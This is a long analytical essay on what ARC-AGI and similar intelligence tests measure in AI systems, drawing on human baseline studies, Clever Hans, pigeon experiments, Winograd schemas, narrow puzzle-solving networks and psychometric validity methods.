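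Solving this puzzle requires only the concepts of objects, holes and counting. It is hard because the solver has to discover that the rectangles act as a key to the rest of the grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that puzzles with such made-up symbols were a major challenge for the strongest AI systems.

### What the score leaves out

The score for both grid versions is the share of puzzles solved. It measures skill but, unlike the formula, does not divide by priors or experience. Systems A and B, which differ ninefold in the example above, would both get full marks for the puzzle.

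*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) states that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, so that all test-takers have similar priors. Applied strictly, this rule excludes every large language model, because these models are trained on much of the internet, including discussions of geometry, puzzles and ARC itself. Yet nearly all the ARC scores people now quote come from such models.

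The design also limits experience only within each puzzle. Chollet put 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles online in 2019, and a developer can add any number of similar ones to a model's training data. The theory counts that training as experience, but the score does not account for it.

The formula also doesn't count computing power, although Chollet mentioned in 2019 that one could add it. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize has since shown the cost per puzzle beside each score, so readers can at least see whether a system solved the puzzles cheaply.

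### Harder grids, then games

Competitions showed that a system could solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without much abstraction. In 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, and all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful entries searched through huge numbers of candidate programs for one that fitted the examples. ARC Prize concluded that a large fraction of the puzzles were of little use for measuring general intelligence. Leakage was another worry, because by 2024 the organisers had given entrants roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles, and each score gave a small hint about what those puzzles contained.

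For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tried to write puzzles that resist this kind of search, mostly by combining rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the place of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't find the last position without working through all the others. In a third, shapes stack on one side of the grid, and the colour of their outline determines which side.

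These changes make it more important to keep several intermediate results in mind. For people, that probably brings the puzzles closer to the difficult Raven problems. The effect on machines is less clear, because they can store intermediate results as easily as BETTERAVEN did.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 games, in which the player knows which actions are available but not what they do or what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people. Chollet suggested something similar in 2019, when he listed the all-or-nothing scoring of the grid puzzles as a weakness. He proposed letting the test-taker ask for new examples and measuring how much feedback it needed.

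This comes closer to the formula, because the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. But it counts only experience within the game, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen any, if both take the same number of actions.

### How well do people do?

ARC Prize describes its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so the claim depends on good data about people, which was scarce for years. Two people had tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and solved 97% and 98%, but they weren't chosen to represent the public. In *Fast and flexible* (2021), an early study of 40 of the puzzles, participants averaged 83.8%. For *H-ARC*, Solim LeGris and colleagues then collected attempts at all 800 public puzzles from more than 1,700 people, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder evaluation puzzles.

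For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize ran a study with 407 people in San Diego. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. ARC Prize then listed the human panel's score as 100%.

This 100% means that at least one person in a group solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved them all. Pooling results raises machines' scores too. In 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the puzzles, and all the entries together solved 49%. A fair comparison with a single AI system needs the average individual's score, which has been disputed.

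Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in an average of 75% of attempts per puzzle, and solved 66% of all attempted test grids. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a much lower figure, on the grounds that the 75% mostly reflects the easy training puzzles. An average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set on which ARC Prize tests AI models. ARC Prize had said that 9 or 10 people attempted each puzzle, so on average, people succeeded in at most 4.8/9 = 53% of attempts.

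The calculation depends heavily on the number of attempts. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or 7.3 per grid. If these puzzles had about that many attempts, the average would be 4.8/7.3 = 66%, which is the figure in the paper. But the totals include candidate puzzles that the organisers later dropped, so they don't prove the post wrong. ARC Prize has released the underlying data, so somebody could use it to settle the matter.

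The post also points out that some puzzles may have qualified by luck. If one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 26%. Participants who earned $5 per solution in a fixed time had a reason to skip hard puzzles, so the study may underestimate what people can do when they persist.

In the study for ARC-AGI-3, 458 members of the public each had one attempt at games they had never seen. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", again meaning that at least two people finished each one. But on the 25 public games, players finished in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

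ARC Prize has also changed which human performance counts as 100%. At first it compared the number of actions an AI system took on each level with the number taken by the second-best person. One lucky early choice by that person could set a standard that nobody else could reach by reasoning, so ARC Prize switched to the median player. It also let especially efficient play on one level make up for poor play on another, up to a limit. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but a perfect score now represents roughly the efficiency of a typical player rather than nearly the best one.

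### Do the puzzles measure reasoning in people?

In 2019, Chollet wrote that ARC's validity was not established and called for large studies of people to investigate it. An obvious study would give the same people ARC puzzles and an established test of figural reasoning, which, like Raven's matrices, uses shapes instead of words. Suppose 100 people took both and their scores correlated at 0.63.

A correlation of 0.63 would mean that the two tests share about 40% of their variance, though with only 100 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.74. Measurement error also lowers any observed correlation. If both tests had a reliability of 0.80, the correlation between what they consistently measure would be 0.63/0.80 = 0.79. This result would suggest that ARC puzzles belong with other tests of abstract reasoning, at least for people.

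But both tests use visual patterns, so such a correlation could come partly from skill with patterns rather than general reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how ARC scores correlate with verbal reasoning and with traits that should be irrelevant, such as patience with an awkward grid editor. The near-zero correlations for Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test served the same purpose.

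In their San Diego study, Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and any of the background factors that participants reported, including occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and aptitude for puzzles. They take this as a sign that ARC-AGI-2 measures general problem-solving and not specialised knowledge.

The finding can also count against their interpretation. People with a strong mathematical background tend to do well on tests of fluid reasoning, and people who are good at puzzles should do well on these. If ARC-AGI-2 measures fluid reasoning, one would expect at least a modest relationship between these strengths and scores. Perhaps the participants judged their own abilities inaccurately, or each attempted too few puzzles for a reliable individual score. In either case, the missing relationship is weak evidence about whether specialised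 knowledge helps.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, calls ARC a "culture-fair" test because it relies on core knowledge. Psychologists once called Raven's matrices culture-fair too, before they found that later generations scored far higher on them. One weakness Chollet himself listed is that nobody knows exactly which knowledge is innate, or whether ARC captures it.

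ARC also lacks a detailed account of how people solve its puzzles, like the one Carpenter and colleagues produced for Raven's. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) provides some material for such an account. It includes a public record of every action participants took on a set of ARC-type puzzles, and their most common solutions.

### Why this evidence does not carry over to machines

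Chollet expected an ARC solver to be widely useful partly because human scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict success across cognitive tasks. But his chess argument, in the same paper, rules out that kind of inference for machines. By that argument, even a high correlation between people's scores on ARC and on reasoning tests wouldn't show what an ARC score means for a language model. He called his predictions for an ARC solver "highly speculative" and compared them with the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

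In 2025, Claas Beger and colleagues examined whether models that answer correctly have found the rule the puzzle's author intended. They used ConceptARC, a collection of easier grid puzzles that each centre on a concept such as inside and outside, and asked models to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But the models' rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features of the grids that happened to fit.

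When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply because they often failed to apply a rule that they had stated correctly. A substantial share of their rules were right, so accuracy alone understated their ability at abstraction in this format, while it overstated that ability in the other.

The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of how it solved a puzzle, since it may have used a different one. Several rules can also fit the same few examples, and an unintended rule is not always worse. A stronger test would use new grids on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. The models in the study were from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

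Scores on the three versions provide another check. The table combines figures from Chollet and colleagues for 2025 with later ones from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
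| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 rank the models of 2026 in nearly the same order, so ARC-AGI-2 works much like an extension of ARC-AGI-1 to harder puzzles. The extension was needed because ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the best systems. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from three companies, all score 98.5% on it. Perhaps the few puzzles they still miss are faulty or ambiguous.

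Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2 but by seventy on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games that members of the public can work out within a session. If solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed a general ability to learn new things quickly, models that solve more than 80% of them should also be able to learn these games, but several could not. A high ARC-AGI-2 score was therefore a poor guide to performance on a different task from the same designers. The models may still have been able to infer rules, because the games also require other things, such as exploring and remembering what has happened over many moves.

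Some of these gaps may also come from the harness. For example, GPT-6 is listed at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness.

It is hard to tell whose ability a score reflects when people build a system for the competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open language model separately write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, with no single decisive one. Some of the information needed to solve the puzzles came from the developer and counts as priors in Chollet's theory, but the score does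 not show how much.

### From fluid intelligence to a remaining gap

The claims that Chollet and ARC Prize make for the tests have changed as scores have risen. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, and that its scope would be close to that of human cognition. In January 2025, shortly after the o3 preview results, he made a much weaker claim (reposted in Willison, 2025). He described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, and said that a system that passed it had "non-zero fluid intelligence" but that one could infer little from this about how close the system was to human intelligence.

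AI systems beat ARC-AGI-2 in about a year and a half. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives the top competition score in 2025 as 24%. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that the winner had reached 91.25% on the private puzzles and that four teams had passed the 85% needed for the main prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so these results did not depend on the largest commercial models. AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3 even faster. The news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

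Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. This fits ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which now says the tests are meant to highlight the "remaining gap" between AI and people.

Critics can reasonably call this moving the goalposts. The 2019 prediction about an ARC solver's scope and the 2025 statement are hard to reconcile. ARC Prize also chose the later puzzles partly because machines failed at them, and described ARC-AGI-2 as targeting what is "feasible for humans but still out of reach for AI". A test built this way will at first show a large gap between people and machines, whatever their general abilities. A test built from tasks that are feasible for machines but out of reach for people, such as multiplying fifty-digit numbers without pen and paper,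 would show a large gap in the other direction.

The defence of revising ARC-AGI is that scientists improve their instruments as they find faults in them. The dates partly support this, since the new versions were not just a reaction to models that had passed the old ones. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before the o3 preview, because the 2020 competition had shown that the puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search. In 2019, Chollet had called for competitions to find such shortcuts. He had also proposed an interactive test more than six years before ARC-AGI-3 appeared.

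This defends the changes to the tests better than the changes to what a score is supposed to show. Cronbach and Meehl would want new data for any revised claim. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, but the claim about what passing shows has become weaker. Testing the definition would take a different kind of study. In 2019, Chollet planned to compare how difficult people find each puzzle with an approximation of its generalization difficulty, and said that a lack of correlation would count against the formal measure. A new version of ARC tests AI systems rather than the theory.

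ARC Prize could avoid the contradiction by treating a pass on each test as necessary, but not sufficient, for general intelligence. Any system that learns as efficiently as a person should then pass, so a system that failed would lack something it needs. A system that passed could still lack something else, so it would be consistent to keep adding tests. But this view is hard to reconcile with the claim, also on ARC Prize's website, that ARC-AGI is the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. A rise from 3% to 96% on one necessary condition could be a large or small step towards general intelligence, depending on how many other conditions there are and how hard they are to meet.

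The same problem affects the foundation's use of the ARC-AGI-3 study. When it released the human data, it wrote that "We do not yet have AGI" and presented the dataset as proof. GPT-6.2's perfect score removes that evidence but doesn't show that we now have AGI. Before launching ARC-AGI-4, the foundation could state what a passing system should be able to do outside the benchmark, such as which kinds of research problems it should solve that earlier models could not. Researchers could then test that prediction once a system passes.

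## What has passed such tests without the ability?

Nobody could build Block's machine that stores every possible conversation, but real animals and programs have passed tests without the ability the tests seemed to require. These cases show what kinds of shortcuts occur and how researchers can detect them. They also affect how much a pass should raise our confidence that a system is general.

### The horse that did sums

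In 1904, crowds in Berlin came to see a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add, read, spell, recognize musical notes and know the day of the week for any date. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was probably not signalling on purpose, because Hans also answered other people correctly.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports testing the horse on the same kinds of question with and without a questioner who knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the sums knowing the totals.

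Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and found that 89% of answers were right when the horse could see the questioner, but only 6% when it could not, so the answers were evidently coming from the questioner. The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads up a little without realizing it, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

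A weaker control would not have revealed the cue. Earlier blinders were so small that Hans could sometimes see around them, and one observer who used them still got correct answers half the time. Newspapers reported that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

Hans the horse was tested on arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, but he answered nearly every question by tapping in front of someone who knew when he should stop. One cue from that person was enough for all four subjects, so the variety of his successes did not make them stronger evidence of ability, as it usually would.

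### Pigeons with the right training

In the mirror test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can't see it directly, and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find it. The psychologist Gordon Gallup found that chimpanzees could do this after long experience with mirrors. He concluded that they had a self-concept, and that hardly any animals besides humans and the great apes had one.

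Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons for 10 to 15 hours to use a mirror to find a dot on their bodies that they couldn't see directly, as Epstein (1981) recounts in *On Pigeons and People*. With no mirror present, they rewarded each bird for pecking blue dots on parts of its body that it could see. They also rewarded it for facing a mirror and then turning to peck the place on the wall where a dot had just flashed. For the test, they put a dot on the bird's breast and a bib round its neck that hid the dot whenever the bird lowered its head. None of the three birds pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered. When the researchers uncovered it, the birds soon began bobbing and pecking towards the dot, although they received no food and had never been near a mirror while they had dots on their bodies.

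The pigeon result is less secure than Pfungst's. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* notes that other researchers failed to replicate the experiment. A later team did get pigeons to peck at marks on their bodies after training them with food, according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*. The magpie paper reports that magpies passed the test without such training, but pigeons have not, so the same performance seems to have different causes in different animals.

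The ability may also have parts. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) distinguish noticing that the image moves when one moves from understanding that the image is oneself, and they credit pigeons with only the first. A single pass-or-fail result would hide this difference.

The pigeons' other famous problem comes from Wolfgang Köhler, who hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees in a room with a wooden box. After several failed jumps, one chimpanzee paced about, then suddenly moved the box towards the banana, climbed on it and got the fruit. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave pigeons a smaller version of the problem, with a cardboard box and a toy banana, in *'Insight' in the pigeon*.

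They taught some birds to push the box towards a green spot, with no banana present. Separately, they taught the same birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck the banana, and they left each bird alone with the banana until the bird stopped flying or jumping at it. In the test there was no green spot, and the box stood some way from the banana. The first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then rather suddenly pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it.

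Other birds, with parts of the training left out, showed which parts mattered:

- Two birds that could climb and peck but had never learned to push left the box where it was.
- Two that had learned to push, but not towards anything, pushed the box all over the floor. One of them stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes.
- Two that had learned to peck the banana but not to climb stretched towards it and soon gave up.

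Unlike Hans, the successful birds solved the problem, and Epstein and colleagues call their performance "genuinely novel" because nobody had ever rewarded them for pushing the box towards the banana. But the experiment undermines the inference from a sudden solution to a special faculty of insight. Köhler's chimpanzees had probably learned to push and climb beforehand too. *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon* simulated a learner with relevant experience and found similarly sudden improvements.

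One could instead conclude that the pigeons have more ability than they are usually credited with. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021) argues that apparent differences in intelligence between species come largely from the tasks researchers use. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers who study insight in people define and test it differently from those who study it in animals (Shupe, 2024).

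Someone who saw only the test could not have known how much the pigeons' performance depended on their training. Evaluators of AI are usually in the same position, because most developers don't publish all their training data.

### Should the lower explanation win?

Comparative psychologists have a rule for such cases, called Morgan's canon. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. They would therefore assume that a horse that might be reading either posture or numbers is reading posture.

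Critics object that the canon favours the simpler explanation before there is any evidence for it. People often do use the rule this way, though the objection is slightly unfair to Morgan, who wrote that simplicity is no guarantee of truth and later allowed the higher explanation where independent evidence showed that the animal had the faculty. If two explanations fit the results equally well, the honest conclusion is that nobody yet knows which is right. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed in 2008 that researchers drop the canon and accept whichever explanation the evidence supports.

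It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. Suppose a chimpanzee takes food only when a stronger rival can't see it. The chimpanzee may understand what the rival sees, or it may have learned dozens of separate rules about walls, distances and the angle of a rival's head. The rules involve only lower faculties, but understanding would be more economical because it is one explanation instead of dozens. The problem is worse with AI models, because there is no agreed scale from lower to higher processes in a machine.

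A psychologist who always follows the canon will rarely credit a horse with arithmetic, but will also tend to overlook abilities that animals have. Someone who applied it to AI could explain away any score as pattern matching, so no test result could change that verdict.

### Errors that give the method away

The posture explanation made predictions that the arithmetic explanation did not, so Pfungst could test it without relying on the canon. If Hans was counting, the questioner's distance should not have mattered. Hans responded accurately up to three and a half metres, did much worse beyond that, and gave no correct answers beyond four and a half. Hans also made mistakes of one tap too many or too few, which looked like slips in counting, but Pfungst could produce them by moving his head a fraction of a second late or early.

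Alex Taylor and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). Each process that could produce a correct answer has its own limits, biases and typical errors, and researchers can predict these signatures and then look for them. Carpenter and colleagues did something similar when they checked that FAIRAVEN failed on the same matrix problems as students.

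*PotARCin* (2026) comes close to this approach for grid puzzles. It tests whether models can produce the output grid and adds five other checks of the same rule (defining it, classifying, generating, editing and inverting). On the training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid 87.6% of the time but passed all five checks on only 37.6% of puzzles. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, produced the right grid only 63.4% of the time but passed all five checks on 38.6% of puzzles, so the two models were about level on the fuller test of whether they had grasped the rules.

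Some of the drop occurs because a model has to pass all five checks. A model that passed each check 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The comparison between the two models is more informative, since both faced the same five checks.

Signatures are also limited as evidence. A calculator can add even though it never makes the human error of forgetting to carry a digit. A language model trained on human writing may reproduce typical human errors without going through the process that causes them in people. An evaluator therefore has to derive the expected errors from an account of the process, rather than just check whether a machine fails where people do.

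### Chess, IQ tests and pronouns

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who could devise a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was a reasonable guess when every strong chess player was a person. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could play only chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

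Deep Blue did play superb chess, whereas the horse Hans could not do arithmetic at all. The theory that playing chess well requires broader intellectual ability was wrong, because it overlooked the possibility of playing well by searching far more positions than a person can.

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a program with fewer than a thousand lines of code could pass many IQ tests. It recognized common types of question, such as number series, and applied a fixed routine to each. It scored close to 100, the human average, on most of a dozen published tests, including several from popular books by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only about 60 on two others. A person who scored 105 on one IQ test would be very unlikely to score 60 on the next, so the gap, which the Eysenck tests alone would not have revealed, suggests that the program depended on familiar question types.

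The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, was a more careful attempt to exclude such programs. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the system must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and the designers tried to avoid sentences that a program could settle by noting which words tend to occur together. They expected a system to need common sense about things like containers.

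At a Winograd Schema Challenge competition in 2016, the best entry got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models with further training on similar sentences were getting more than 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the challenge, concluded that the systems had beaten it but that common-sense reasoning remained unsolved.

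One problem was that some items allowed a shortcut. If a sentence says that lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, a program can work out who "they" are just by knowing that "lions" and "predators" often appear together. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed giving credit only when a model answered both versions of a sentence correctly. A model that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both, so it gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Under this stricter scoring, and without extra training on such sentences, popular language models of the time did no better than chance. This is little evidence about the far stronger models of 2026, but it shows that a model could score above 90% with very little of the ability the challenge was meant to detect.

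### Programs that solve only grid puzzles

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI with the chess example in mind, so it is a good example of how far a test can exclude specialized systems. Developers have built many systems that do nothing but solve its puzzles, and most are small neural networks. A network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Large language models have hundreds of billions or more.

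*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes two of the smallest models, CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its answer to a puzzle over repeated passes. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a simplified version of the Tiny Recursive Model did slightly better than the original. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the worked examples in the puzzles it had to solve. In the results of the 2026 competition, Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

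*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It generates candidate programs by evolutionary search, in which hand-written pattern-matchers suggest promising changes, such as ones involving movement or counting. It solves 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), in about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time each.

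The table sets these systems beside two general models that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for October 2026.

| System | Description | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Puzzles only, 76,000 parameters | 20–34% | – |
| Vakde's network | Puzzles only | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Puzzles only, 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified recursive model | Puzzles only | 50% | 8.3% |
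| AlexNot | Puzzles only, no neural network | – | 13.3% |
| 2026 contest entry | Trained from scratch, 76 million parameters | – | 35.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | General model from NVIDIA | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Beam 1.0 | General model from Reflection | 74.0% | 23.5% |

A network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch for a puzzle contest, scores 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Beam. Beam can hold a conversation and write code, and the network almost certainly can't do either. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so a small difference wouldn't be meaningful, but one this large is hard to dismiss.

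A defender of the test can reply that 36% is not a pass, since the target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* is 85%. All the puzzle-only systems in the table fall far short of that. Frieder's entry, which scored above 85% on the public leaderboard, runs on a language model with 176 billion parameters. Perhaps puzzle-only systems can solve just the easier puzzles, and the rest require a system with broader abilities.

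This is a good reply to anyone who says that specialists have passed ARC-AGI-2. But it means giving up partial scores as measurements of ability, and people constantly use them that way. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) compares the Tiny Recursive Model's 7.8% with 3.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 1.3% for DeepSeek-R1, both general reasoning models of 2025. If a higher score meant more fluid intelligence, the tiny network would have had more of it than either. The reply also doesn't show that the entries that pass are general. Frieder pruned and compressed the language model to fit the contest's hardware, and trained one of the submitted versions further by reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the entry's score how many of the original model's other abilities survived.

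Case and Danger interpret their result differently, saying that AlexNot shows "non-trivial fluid intelligence" because it solves unfamiliar puzzles at very little cost. Chollet's definition partly supports them, since it rewards learning from few examples. They also built a second version that recovers differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements, so the method isn't limited to grids. But the developers had to adapt the method from grids to equations themselves. By Chollet's reasoning about chess programs, that step is evidence of the developers' generality rather than the program's.

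### What a pass is worth

All these cases affect a single number, the rate at which narrow systems pass. Suppose that 20% of the systems an evaluator might test are general, that general systems pass 90% of the time and that narrow ones pass 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passes is general is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.18}{0.22} = 0.82.$$

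A pass raises the probability that a system is general from 20% to 82%, so the test is useful. If the test becomes famous and developers build systems for it, narrow systems may start passing half the time. A pass would then be much weaker evidence, raising the probability only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40) = 31%, even though general systems pass as often as before and the tasks are no easier.

A famous test may also attract specialized systems, which lowers the share of general systems among those that take it. The table shows the effect if that share falls to 5%, and what a failure would mean in each case.

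| General systems among those tested | Narrow systems that pass | Probability of being general after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

If general systems really do pass 90% of the time, failing the test is still evidence against generality even when developers have trained for it and passing is no longer evidence of generality. This somewhat supports treating passing ARC-AGI as a necessary condition for general intelligence.

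More tests can make up for the loss only if a narrow system would need a different shortcut for each. If half of the narrow systems pass each test, and passing one doesn't make a narrow system more likely to pass another, it takes five passes in a row to bring the probability that a system has the ability back to 82%. If one shortcut works on all five tests, as reading posture did for Hans, the probability stays at 31%.

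These percentages are invented, and for most real tests nobody knows how often narrow systems pass. Researchers can find out by building such systems and testing them. Sanghi and Dowe did this for IQ tests, and the developers of the puzzle networks have done it for ARC-AGI, whether or not they intended to. The ARC-AGI results suggest that specialized systems would pass if the pass mark on ARC-AGI-2 were 30%, and that a pass mark of 85% would have failed every puzzle-only system in the table above.

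### Hidden tasks and new tasks

The usual defence against developers who build systems to pass a particular test is to keep its tasks secret. This works well against memorized answers and against systems fitted too closely to the published examples. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, entrants practise on public games and ARC Prize scores them on hidden ones. When it awarded the first mid-season prize, ARC Prize noted that one entrant had found results on the public games to be a poor guide to the leaderboard.

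Test tasks are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model normally requires sending them to the company's servers. ARC Prize therefore has a semi-private set for testing these models and a fully private one for contest entries that run offline. Models can also become familiar with a test without seeing its hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of plain digits with no mention of ARC or of colours, used the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

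Even if a test's tasks stay completely secret, a system that specializes in their format can still pass. ARC Prize says that standings on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 come from the semi-private puzzles, so the 76-million-parameter network scored its 35.69% on puzzles that nobody had published. It had become good at puzzles of that kind, a real but narrow skill, rather than memorizing the answers. If half of the narrow systems that pass a test do so by memorizing, hiding the tasks cuts their pass rate from 50% to 25%, and a pass then raises the probability of generality to 47%, which is higher than 31% but still far below 82%.

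To restore the rest, the evaluator needs a kind of task that developers did not expect, preferably chosen after they have finished the system. Once developers have seen that kind of task, they can prepare for it, so the next test needs a new one. ARC-AGI-3 served this purpose for a few months, until models' scores on it rose steeply. The rise may reflect better general abilities, preparation for this kind of game, or both, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone.

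New tasks are most useful when the evaluator designs them around a suspected shortcut. Pfungst's hidden cards were no harder to read than the visible ones; they only removed the cue the horse was using. The paired Winograd sentences do the same to a program that relies on word association. An evaluator must think of the shortcut before building such a test, so the test can't rule out methods that nobody has suspected.

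Another problem with an unfamiliar kind of task is that nobody knows how consistent its scores are, what they correlate with, or how well ordinary people do on it. By the time researchers have collected that evidence, developers will usually have had time to train models for the task.

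## How much of a score comes from the way the test is run?

A system can pass a test through a shortcut, without the ability the test is meant to measure. It can also have the ability and fail because of how the evaluator runs the test. A pupil who knows the history may fail an exam because they can't read the examiner's handwriting. Similarly, an AI model may work out the rules of a game but fail because it loses its reasoning between moves.

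Psychologists use the term method variance for differences in scores that come from how a test is given. It is one form of construct-irrelevant variance, so a longer test doesn't remove it.

### Telling an ability from a format

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to detect method variance. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the scores. Suppose an evaluator tests many AI models on inferring rules and on planning, testing each ability once with coloured grids and once with written descriptions. The correlations in this table are invented, and the figures in brackets are the reliabilities of the four tests.

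| | Rules, grids | Planning, grids | Rules, text | Planning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, grids | (0.90) | | | |
| Planning, grids | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Rules, text | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| Planning, text | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.90) |

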